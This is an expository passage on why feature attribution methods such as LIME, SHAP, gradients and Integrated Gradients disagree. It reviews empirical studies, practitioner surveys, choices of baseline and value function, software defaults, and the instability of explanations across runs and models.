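Krishna and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. To limit sampling noise, they increased the number of samples for each method until the explanations barely changed, or used far more samples than usual. The disagreements they found therefore come mostly from differences between the methods, and more computing time would not remove them.

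One of their two main tables of data came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The models used seven features, including age, race and the number of prior crimes, to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant as high or low risk. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. These were the worst cases, and the 14 pairs didn't necessarily correlate negatively on average.

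Across models and measures, the plain gradient closely matched SmoothGrad, and gradient times input closely matched Integrated Gradients. However, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which use unscaled slopes, disagreed with the other two.

Methods sometimes disagreed more on the other main tabular data set, German Credit, which describes loan applicants using 20 features, than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because more features can be ranked in more ways, though they saw no drastic change overall when they added two data sets, the larger with 128 features. On that largest data set, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated much less with the other methods. Explanations of neural networks disagreed at least as much as those of logistic regression, which fits the idea that complex models are harder to summarize with one number per feature.

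The German Credit models were right only 64 to 73 percent of the time, and the neural network was the least accurate of the four. A lender would probably not use a model this inaccurate, and the study doesn't show how much the methods would disagree about a more accurate one.

The methods disagreed most on text. The model sorted sentences from the AG News collection into four categories, and Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average about one of the 11 words, or fewer, had the same position in both lists. The plain gradient and gradient times input did better on feature agreement, at 0.61. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.11.

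Rank agreement is a harsh measure for lists this long. Suppose that two methods produce the same list of 11 words, except that one puts an extra word at the top and so pushes every other word down one place. They share 10 of 11 words, but their rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses:

(1/*k*) Σ (1 − |rank in A − rank in B| / *k*), summed over the features in both lists.

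This gives the two lists a score of 0.83. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with this measure and with versions of rank correlation and pairwise agreement that use only the top features, but they still consider the overall disagreement moderate to high. Some improvement was inevitable for weighted rank agreement, because it can never be lower than rank agreement.

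For images, they used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and explained its predictions for 1,449 photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of each photograph, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Among the gradient methods, which scored individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, or essentially none.

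Krishna and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that feature size matters. The evidence is suggestive, but the comparison changed both the methods and the feature size, since no pair of methods scored both regions and pixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed on tables, which have no pixels. But the other gradient methods also gave very different pixel scores, including some that had matched closely on tables. A photograph has far fewer marked regions than pixels, so methods should agree more easily on how to rank the regions.

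Later summaries sometimes oversimplify these results. Sarpong and Commey credit the study with finding "median rank correlations below 0.5" between methods that people treat as interchangeable. But the study uses 0.50 as the threshold for calling a disagreement non-trivial, and not all of its results fall below that, since LIME and Kernel SHAP reached 0.90 on image regions. Sarpong and Commey argue more convincingly that many reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities, so a low correlation is no evidence that either method has failed. A low correlation would still matter to someone who reads both methods' lists as "the important features".

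### What later studies found

The clearest replication is that gradient methods show the same pattern of agreement on brain scans as on COMPAS. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) explained models of brain scans and found correlations of at least 0.96 between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The plain gradient had little or no relation to either, and in one case its correlation with Integrated Gradients was −0.35.

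*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest of the newer comparisons. It covers four data sets of network traffic, on which models have to detect attacks, with 10,000 samples and 66 pairs of explanations from each. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the data set. Part of this disagreement may come from the models rather than only from the methods, because many of the pairs explained different models. Some pairs also used versions of the methods that El-Mahmoud and colleagues had modified to respect the rules of network traffic. In one comparison that used the same neural network and changed only the method, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14.

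Other studies of LIME and SHAP have found anything from weak to strong agreement:

- *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods on German Credit. If the model used the data set's 20 original features, two random lists would share five.
- *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that the eight features LIME and SHAP shared in their top tens had a Spearman correlation of 0.52. With so few features, that is not statistically distinguishable from no relation.
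- *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found between one and four shared features in the top five. A random forest had four for every stage of the disease, and logistic regression averaged 2.5.
- *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, on signals from eye movements, found a rank correlation of 0.83 for a random forest but only 0.24 for a single decision tree.

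The last two studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on the model. However, both compared local LIME explanations of selected cases with global SHAP rankings, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing single cases with an average rather than from the methods themselves.

Two studies found strong agreement among other methods. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used brain-wave recordings to detect depression. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights broad areas of an input, had a Kendall correlation of 0.93. This coefficient is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, which explained forecasts of data-center temperatures, SHAP, Integrated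 Gradients and permutation importance had rank correlations of 0.88 to 1.00 with each other, but LIME's correlations with them were only 0.44 to 0.71. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values across a data set and measures how much worse the model performs, so it normally gives a global ranking, and agreement on global rankings can hide conflicts over individual predictions.

Images provide further evidence that the size of the features matters. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compared methods on 200 small pictures of clothing, pixel by pixel. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of only 0.22, far from the 0.90 that Krishna and colleagues found for image regions, although the models and pictures were different too. The study also illustrates how much depends on the measure:

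| Pair of methods | Rank correlation, all pixels | Overlap, top 10 percent of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Integrated Gradients is closer to LIME by rank correlation but closer to SHAP by overlap among the most important pixels. Overlap is probably the better guide to what a person would see on a highlighted picture, because rank correlation also counts the order of the unimportant pixels, which make up most of a ranking. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.10.

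Studies also define overlap in different ways. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared Grad-CAM and LIME by dividing the area that both methods highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted. The scores on photographs were often below 0.4. If the two methods highlight areas of equal size, a score of 0.4 means that 57 percent of each area lies within the other, so feature agreement would be 0.57.

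*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and Integrated Gradients to rank written explanations of a language model's answers to 10,880 questions, with five explanations per question. The rankings were based on how well each explanation matched the words that had driven the answer. The two methods chose the same top explanation about 20 percent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. Two random rankings would give the same figures, so at least on these two measures, the methods agreed no better than chance, although the paper calls the agreement moderate.

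These studies can't establish a general rate of disagreement, because each covers a few models that researchers happened to choose, and no one has drawn a representative sample of the models that lenders, hospitals or courts use. They do provide evidence that serious conflicts are common enough that a user should not assume a second method would give the same top features.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

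Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs for the neural network trained on COMPAS, with scores for all seven features, and was asked to assume that the model's prediction of high risk was correct. In 68 percent of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Consistent with the measures, everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients saw disagreement.

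Krishna and colleagues selected the pairs for high disagreement, so the 68 percent does not estimate how often explanations conflict. In an appendix, they write that they chose the defendants who "maximized the rank correlation" between the two explanations, but this is probably a slip, because it would have produced the most similar pairs.

Participants who saw a disagreement could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" in 38 percent of cases. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two options, they chose it 66.7 percent of the time. Gradient times input was the least popular, at 7.0 percent. People from companies favored Kernel SHAP 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for academics. These percentages are based on few answers, because 25 people with five pairs each gave at most 125 responses for 15 pairs of methods, or about eight per pair.

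The reasons participants gave had little to do with the model being explained and could not establish which explanation was faithful to a particular prediction. In 33 percent of cases they cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and in 23 percent they said that LIME or SHAP was better for tabular data. A quarter of the reasons for choosing Kernel SHAP were about familiarity.

Another 32 percent of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition can be worse than choosing arbitrarily if the purpose is to find mistakes. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who preferred the more sensible-looking explanation would have discarded that warning.

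The study's most quoted figure is that 86 percent of practitioners used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements. Of the study's 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, and 19 of those answered the questions about doing so, including these 14. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favorite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two said they would use a measure of faithfulness.

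A newer survey had similar results, though it is also small and asks about explanation methods in general. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of whom had used feature attribution. When asked why they had chosen their method, with more than one answer allowed, 53 percent cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47 percent popularity and 29 percent rigorous research. About three quarters said the explanations had helped them at least moderately, but 44 percent did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

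## Why do correctly computed explanations differ?

Most of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found arises because the methods compute different quantities. To calculate how much income contributed to an applicant's score, someone must first specify whom to compare the applicant with, what the model should output when income is unknown, and several other things. Sarpong and Commey classify methods by five such choices: the value function, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs and, for methods such as DeepLIFT, the rule for passing scores back through a network. Users also choose the unit of input and the scale of the output, often unknowingly, by accepting the software's defaults.

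### The baseline

Under the invented credit score *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b*² + 0.1*a*, an applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 had Shapley values of 0.6 for income and 0.5 for the repayment record, relative to a baseline of (0, 0), a person with no income and the worst possible record. If the income scale extends beyond 1, we can also compare the same applicant with a person at (2, 0), who has twice the applicant's income and the worst possible record.

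| Income | Repayment record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (applicant) | 1 (applicant) | 1.1 |
| 1 (applicant) | 0 (baseline) | 0.1 |
| 2 (baseline) | 1 (applicant) | 2.2 |
| 2 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) | 0.2 |

Replacing the baseline's income with the applicant's lowers the score by 0.1 if the repayment record is 0 and by 1.1 if it is 1. Income's Shapley value is the average, −0.6. Changing the repayment record from 0 to 1 adds 2.0 before income is replaced and 1.0 afterward, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Income was the main reason for a good score under the first baseline, but it is a reason against one under the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both results are correct because the applicant earns more than the first comparison person and less than the second.

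Attributions from other methods that use a baseline change in the same way. With a baseline of (2, 0), occlusion gives income −1.1 and Integrated Gradients gives it −0.43. The plain gradient uses no baseline and stays at 1.1, since a small increase in income would still improve the score.

Marginal SHAP usually compares the input with a whole set of background records. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the result is the average of the Shapley values computed for each record, with that record as the only baseline. If half of the background is at (0, 0) and half at (2, 0), income's values of 0.6 and −0.6 cancel, so income receives zero and the repayment record receives 1.0. A reader could wrongly conclude that income played no part.

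Sundararajan and Najmi treat this dependence as useful. To explain a refusal, a lender could pick a baseline that matches the applicant on features the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then receive zero attribution, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. The same baseline would be useless for an age-discrimination audit, because age would receive zero attribution however the model used it.

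### Should a feature the model never reads get credit?

Suppose that a model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, and that the two features are always equal in the data, each 0 or 1 with even odds. They could be two credit bureaus' records of the same missed payment. For a person with both features at 1, the two value functions differ in one row:

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
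|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal version fills in *x*₁ without regard to *x*₂, so learning *x*₂ doesn't change the expected prediction. The conditional version sets *x*₁ to 1 because *x*₂ = 1. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal SHAP values of (0.5, 0) and conditional SHAP values of (0.25, 0.25).

Shapley's uniqueness proof can't settle whether the marginal or conditional version is better. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that its conditions apply to the value function, and a feature that the model ignores can still get credit by changing a conditional value function. They consider this a serious fault. An auditor who had prohibited a feature could see a large conditional score for it and wrongly conclude that the model used it. In Sundararajan and Najmi's test, a linear model of diabetes progression used three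 of ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) adds that the marginal version has a practical advantage, because its calculation can leave out every feature the model doesn't use.

The main argument for conditional SHAP is that the marginal version evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as a person whose two bureau records contradict each other. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that changes in the model's output on such inputs cannot be meaningfully interpreted. It also argues that giving unused features an attribution of zero matters little in practice, because most trained models use every feature to some degree.

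Changing the model's output to *x*₁ + 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂) makes the disagreement much larger. The two features are equal in real data, so the added term is always zero and every prediction stays the same. Conditional SHAP still gives (0.25, 0.25), but marginal SHAP now gives (5.5, −5), even though the model's outputs on real data are all 0 or 1. A defender of marginal SHAP can reply that the two models are different, and that their predictions would differ as soon as one bureau made an error. The dispute is about whether an explanation should describe a model's behavior on inputs absent from the data.

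Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, reject both marginal and conditional SHAP. Suppose that job loss causes missed payments and that a model uses both. Marginal SHAP fills in missed payments independently of job loss, so job loss gets no credit for its effect through them. Conditional SHAP infers job loss from missed payments, so missed payments get some of the credit that belongs to job loss. Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which assigns credit to each causal link in a diagram of the features. They show that only DAG-SHAP has four properties they consider critical, but someone who wants to know only which features the model uses has little reason to require those properties. To use DAG-SHAP, a lender would also have to assume or estimate the causal diagram.

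Chen and colleagues argue that the two value functions suit different purposes. The marginal version is safer for checking whether a model uses a feature, because an unused feature always gets zero. But a zero doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the feature, since a feature it uses can also get zero, as income did above.

The name "SHAP" can refer to either version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes both as by far the most common approaches. The term "marginal" is also ambiguous. Sundararajan and Najmi show that attributions can have different totals depending on whether whole records are drawn from the background data or each feature is drawn separately. If the model is *x*₁·*x*₂ and the two features are again always equal,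 the attributions for (1, 1) add up to 0.5 with whole records and 0.75 with separate draws.

### Path, unit and scale

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values take different paths from the baseline to the input, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that they are two ends of a continuum. They split each feature's move into *m* equal steps and compute Shapley values with each step as a separate player. When *m* = 1, this gives the ordinary Shapley value, and as *m* grows, the result approaches Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth.

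On the toy score, with the original baseline of (0, 0), one step gives 0.60 for income and 0.50 for repayment. Two half-steps give 0.52 and 0.58, which reverses the ranking, and as the steps shrink, the values approach 0.43 and 0.67. On a photograph with a black baseline, the straight path of Integrated Gradients passes through darker copies of the whole picture. Shapley values use less realistic pictures, in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged.

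Shapley values also depend on how the input is divided into features. Suppose that a lender approves a loan only if an applicant supplies a payslip, a tax return and proof of address. Compared with supplying nothing, each document receives a third of the credit for an approval. If the software treats the payslip and tax return as one feature, that feature receives half the credit and proof of address receives the other half, up from a third. Credit shifts in the same way when one user scores an image's pixels and another scores its regions. In the example from Captum's *KernelShap* documentation, a 4 × 4 image has 16 features by default, but only four if the user groups the pixels into squares.

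Whether features interact in a model depends on the scale of its output. Suppose two warning flags each add 2 to an applicant's log odds of default, which start at −4. On the log-odds scale the effects add, and occlusion, Shapley values and gradient times input all give each flag 2. In probabilities, the first flag raises the risk from 1.8 to 11.9 percent and the second raises it to 50 percent. Occlusion now gives each flag 38 percentage points, Shapley values give 24, and gradient times input gives 50. Switching from log odds to probabilities can therefore create or remove a conflict between methods.

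### Eight methods as local approximations

Han and colleagues express several of these choices in one formula. An explanation is the simple model *g*, from a class *G*, that minimizes

E[ ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ) ], averaged over ξ drawn from 𝒵.

In this formula, *x*₀ is the input to explain and ξ is a random alteration of it. The distribution 𝒵 is the neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs and how often each occurs. The loss ℓ measures how badly *g* matches the original model *f* on an altered input. With linear models as the class *G*, eight methods correspond to different neighbourhoods and losses:

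| Method | Neighbourhood | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normally distributed noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Input times a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Input times a number approaching 1 | Slopes |
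| LIME | On/off masks, mostly close to the input | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | On/off masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Fall in output when that feature is removed |

The proof for SmoothGrad uses the fact that a linear model's slopes are its weights, which are the same everywhere. The weight that minimizes the average squared distance to a set of slopes is their mean, and SmoothGrad returns the mean slope over noisy copies of the input. The proof for Integrated Gradients works the same way along the line from zero to the input, with an extra factor of the input from the chain rule.

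Han and colleagues checked the theory by computing seven of the methods twice, once with Captum and once by fitting linear models as in the table. On 100 test points from World Health Organization data on life expectancy, the two versions of each method gave very similar results. SmoothGrad also resembled the plain gradient, and the methods that scale or remove features resembled one another.

Those two groups of methods disagree even on a linear model. The risk score from earlier is twice the number of late payments plus three times the number of recent applications. For an applicant with three late payments and one application, the plain gradient returns the weights, 2 and 3, so applications rank first. Gradient times input returns 6 and 3, so late payments rank first. The plain gradient measures how much one more late payment or application would add to the score, while gradient times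 input measures how much the existing ones have contributed.

Han and colleagues prefer methods that recover the original model when that model belongs to the class *G*. For continuous data, this favors the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, because the other methods return the weights multiplied by the input. This test is reasonable for someone who wants the model's formula, but an applicant asking what counted against them probably wants the weights multiplied by the input.

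### The no-free-lunch theorem

No single explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the simple model can reproduce the original one. To make this precise, Han and colleagues define

*d*(*f*, *G*) = min over *g* in *G* of max over all inputs *x* of the loss at *x*.

The quantity *d*(*f*, *G*) is the smallest worst-case error that any explanation in the class can achieve. According to the theorem, if an explanation's error is at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, however small ε is, there is always another neighbourhood in which its error is at least *d*(*f*, *G*) somewhere.

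The proof constructs that neighbourhood:

1. Search all possible inputs for the one where the explanation is most wrong.
2. The error there is at least *d*(*f*, *G*), because no explanation in the class has a smaller worst-case error.
3. Take the straight line from the original input to this worst input as the new neighbourhood. It contains the worst input, so the explanation fails there.

The toy score illustrates the theorem if income stays at 1 and only the repayment record *b* varies, which makes the score *b*² + 0.1. The plain gradient gives a line with a slope of 2, which is almost exact near *b* = 1 but wrong by 1 at *b* = 0. Occlusion gives a line with a slope of 1, which is exact at *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 but wrong by 0.25 halfway between. No line can keep its error below 0.125 across the whole range.

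The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It implies nothing when *f* is itself linear, because *d*(*f*, *G*) is then zero. The neighbourhood in which an explanation fails may also consist of inputs that nobody cares about. Once a user has fixed the neighbourhood and loss, some explanation is best for them, so the theorem does not make all explanations equally good. It does rule out a search for the best explanation that leaves the neighbourhood unspecified.

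Han and colleagues also observed the trade-off in practice. They altered the features that each method had ranked as unimportant, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added small amounts of noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

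Several popular methods fall outside the framework:

- **Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad.** Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these can produce attributions that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain.
- **DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.** Two networks with identical outputs can get different scores, as in the earlier DeepLIFT example. Deep SHAP has the same problem. For the product of three features, all equal to 1, Sundararajan and Najmi show that it gives a half to whichever feature the network multiplies in last and a quarter to each of the others, where Shapley values give a third each.
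- **Methods that drop the sign of the slopes.** A set of weights that are all positive cannot match a model with negative ones. Strictly, this excludes the original gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which show absolute values.

### What the software does by default

Two programs can use the same method name for different calculations. The table shows the defaults for tabular data in the current documentation of SHAP, LIME and Captum.

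| | Kernel SHAP in SHAP | Kernel SHAP in Captum | LIME in its own library | LIME in Captum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Background data from the user | Zero | Training data | Zero |
| Altered inputs | 2,048 plus twice the number of features | 25 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Numerical features | Unchanged | Unchanged | Split into quartiles | Unchanged |
| Features in the result | Top 10 | All | Top 10 | Those with nonzero weights |

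Captum's default baseline of zero may be harmless if the developers have rescaled every feature to average zero. Otherwise, the baseline represents an applicant who has no income and is zero years old. An applicant with no late payments then matches the baseline on that feature, so the feature should receive no attribution, even though having no late payments is favorable.

By default, the SHAP library uses far more altered inputs than Captum. For up to ten features, SHAP's default is enough to cover every possible mask, so the result is exact. With 20 features, SHAP uses 2,088 masks and Captum uses 25, barely more than the 20 attributions it has to estimate. Captum's documentation is inconsistent about its default, with 25 samples in the function definitions and 50 in the accompanying text.

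Two researchers who both report "Kernel SHAP with default settings" may have used different procedures, because the SHAP library changed its default in version 0.47. Before then, Kernel SHAP chose the number of features to keep by a statistical criterion if it had tried under a fifth of the possible masks, and otherwise kept them all. It now keeps at most ten by default, so for a model with 20 features, at least ten get an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model uses them.

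LIME's own library sorts incomes into four bins, each holding a quarter of the income distribution. The coefficient for income compares the applicant's bin with the other three, so it doesn't measure the effect of a raise that leaves the applicant in the same bin. If a user turns binning off, the library draws altered incomes around the average person's income, not the applicant's, unless the user also changes another setting. Captum's version does no binning, but it is hardly local. It weights each altered copy of the applicant's data by exp(−*D*²/2), where *D* is the cosine distance from the original, a measure of the angle between the two inputs. With a baseline of zero, *D* cannot exceed 1, so even the most heavily altered copy gets at least 61 percent of the original's weight.

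Tree SHAP changes its value function depending on whether the user supplies a background data set. According to the SHAP documentation, it computes marginal SHAP if there is one, and otherwise follows the trees and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it. The second procedure only roughly approximates conditional SHAP, though people often describe it as conditional. For a single tree that splits on *x*₁ alone, it gives the two identical bureau records attributions of (0.5, 0), the same as marginal SHAP.

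The output scale also depends on the model. By default, Tree SHAP explains log odds for a classifier from XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, but probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. LIME explains a classifier's probabilities. Comparing LIME with Tree SHAP on an XGBoost credit model therefore means comparing probabilities with log odds, unless someone changes a setting.

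Integrated Gradients varies less. Captum's implementation uses 50 points by default, spaced by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which is exact for the toy score. But users can turn off the multiplication by the distance from the baseline, and the attributions are then average slopes that no longer add up to the difference in output.

### Disagreement that remains when the questions match

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement among methods that remove features to how they fill in the missing features and how much of each interaction they credit to a feature. Its example is the model 3*X*₁*X*₂ + *X*₃ + 2*X*₄, where *X*₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and *X*₄ tends to follow *X*₃. Adding *X*₁ first, with *X*₂ unknown, does not change the expected output, because the positive and negative effects cancel. Adding it last changes the output by 3*x*₁*x*₂, and Shapley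 values credit *X*₁ with half that amount. The marginal effect of *X*₄ is 2*x*₄, while the conditional effect also includes how knowing *X*₄ changes the expected value of *X*₃.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods fill in missing features in the same way, they differ only because of interactions between features. They use this result to look for regions of the data where the methods agree. The result does not extend to gradient methods. The repayment example above has only one feature, so it has no interactions, yet the plain gradient gives 2 and occlusion gives 1 because the effect is curved.

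If two analysts use the same baseline, value function, path, neighbourhood, loss, unit and scale, they should get the same numbers. On the toy score, the SHAP library and Captum should both return 0.60 and 0.50 for Kernel SHAP if each uses the single baseline (0, 0) and enough samples. Any remaining gap would suggest an error or an approximation, such as too few samples, too few points on a path, or a regression that shrinks small weights to zero. More computing time or a different setting can fix these problems, but at default settings the results can vary widely by chance between runs.

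Conditional SHAP is harder to settle because the correct scores depend on the distribution of the features, which nobody knows exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi tried the most direct estimate, averaging the model's output over training records that exactly match the patient on the known features. If no other patient shares any feature value with this one, each feature alone identifies the patient, so all features receive equal credit. On the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise gave sex and body mass index identical scores. Averaging over similar patients instead avoids this, but the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose the required similarity. Two careful analysts can therefore estimate conditional SHAP scores for the same prediction from the same model and disagree, and further queries to the model would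 not show which of them is right.

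## Does one method give the same answer twice?

An analyst who explains the same prediction twice with the same method and settings can get conflicting attributions. This may be because the method draws random samples, because someone retrained the model with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), or because someone replaced the model with another type that makes the same predictions. More computing time per explanation removes only the variation from sampling.

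### Sampling noise

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually query the model on a random sample of altered inputs, so each run uses different data. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that setting a random seed makes LIME repeatable. This only hides the variation, because a different seed would have produced a different answer.

Repeated runs of one method on the same prediction can give very different results. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast-cancer data, and LIME selected only three features consistently. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one prediction with a budget of 200. The sets of features with nonzero scores had an overlap of 0.74, where 1 means identical sets. The paper attributes most of this variation to how Kernel SHAP chooses masks. It includes all masks of certain sizes if the budget allows and picks the rest at random.

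Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. Suppose the exact scores are 0.30 for income and 0.28 for age, and that with 1,000 altered copies the estimated gap between them has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 16 percent of runs will wrongly put age first. With 4,000 copies this falls to 2 percent, and with 16,000 it almost never happens. *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know in advance how many samples a prediction needs. Querying the model takes most of LIME's running time, and *BayLIME* (2020) warns that limiting the queries to save time makes repeated runs less consistent.

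Kernel SHAP often has a second source of noise, the random choice of background records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* drew 100 of these per run and explained each prediction five times. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a large set of borrower records, the leading feature differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. The data have ten features and the runs could use up to 1,024 masks, enough to cover every combination of features, so the variation probably came from the background. On two smaller data sets, the most common leading feature ranked first in about 96 percent of runs. In earlier experiments, explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 records.

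Some users instead summarize the background with K-means, a clustering algorithm. Repeated runs then agree closely, but the summary is a different baseline, so the attributions measure something slightly different. For a decision tree on the same borrower data, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared the top three features from each approach with those from the full background. The two sets differed by more than a reference level in 89 percent of comparisons using K-means, but in only 6 percent of those using random samples.

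### Retraining the same kind of model

Most data sets allow many models that are almost equally accurate, known together as the Rashomon set. Each model in the set has its own exact attributions. Drawing more samples brings an estimate closer to the exact attributions of the model being explained, but it doesn't remove the differences between models.

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that explanations from LIME and two other kinds of interpretation varied across text classifiers trained with 100 different seeds. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) compared this variation with sampling noise. They used breast-cancer data with 30 features, or 435 pairs, and called a pair unstable if its order flipped more than 10 percent of the time.

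| What changed between runs of Kernel SHAP | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 records, same neural network | 11% |
| Background sample of 200 records, same neural network | 4% |
| The neural network, retrained 20 times | 87% |

The last figure is probably too high as a measure of retraining alone, because in most of these experiments each seed also changed the records used for training and the records being explained. In a similar test with XGBoost, keeping the records fixed cut the share of unstable pairs from 37 to 23 percent.

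*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that retraining the model generally affected explanations more than the explainer's sampling noise did on two data sets with fewer than 1,000 records each, but that sampling noise had the greater effect on two with about 45,000. Retrained models probably differ less when there are more training data, while a background sample of 100 stays equally noisy.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes a mechanism for boosted trees, in which each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and the first tree happens to split on income. This split removes much of the signal the two features share, but the remaining errors slightly favor further splits on income, so income accumulates most of the credit over many trees. In another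 run, the first split could fall on the debt-to-income ratio instead, and the predictions would be almost the same.

Repeated runs agree less when the model is larger. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 within groups of features, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.958 for a conventionally tuned model and 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees. Caraker and colleagues also trained models with every combination of seven data samples and seven training seeds. For the tuned model, the training seed accounted for 41 percent of the variation in feature importance and the data sample for 38 percent.

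### Another kind of model with the same predictions

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tests whether models that make the same prediction also produce the same explanation for it. The study trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets with three random seeds, for a total of 360 models. It kept only the test records that all five models put in the same class, an average of 68 percent, and compared the SHAP feature rankings of each pair of models on each record.

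Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 percent had a rank correlation below 0.5, and 18.0 percent had one below 0.3. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. On 20 of the data sets, 76.8 percent of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, which are the ones people read first, and 8.0 percent had no top-three feature in common.

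In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression made identical predictions about the incomes of 200 people. XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the explanation for logistic regression.

This difference doesn't necessarily shrink with more training data. A linear model has no interactions, but a tree ensemble can learn them, for example that experience raises income more for people with more education. If the data contain such interactions, more records bring each model closer to the best model of its type, but the best linear model and the best tree ensemble still differ. Thackshanaramana makes this argument in a theorem about trees and linear models.

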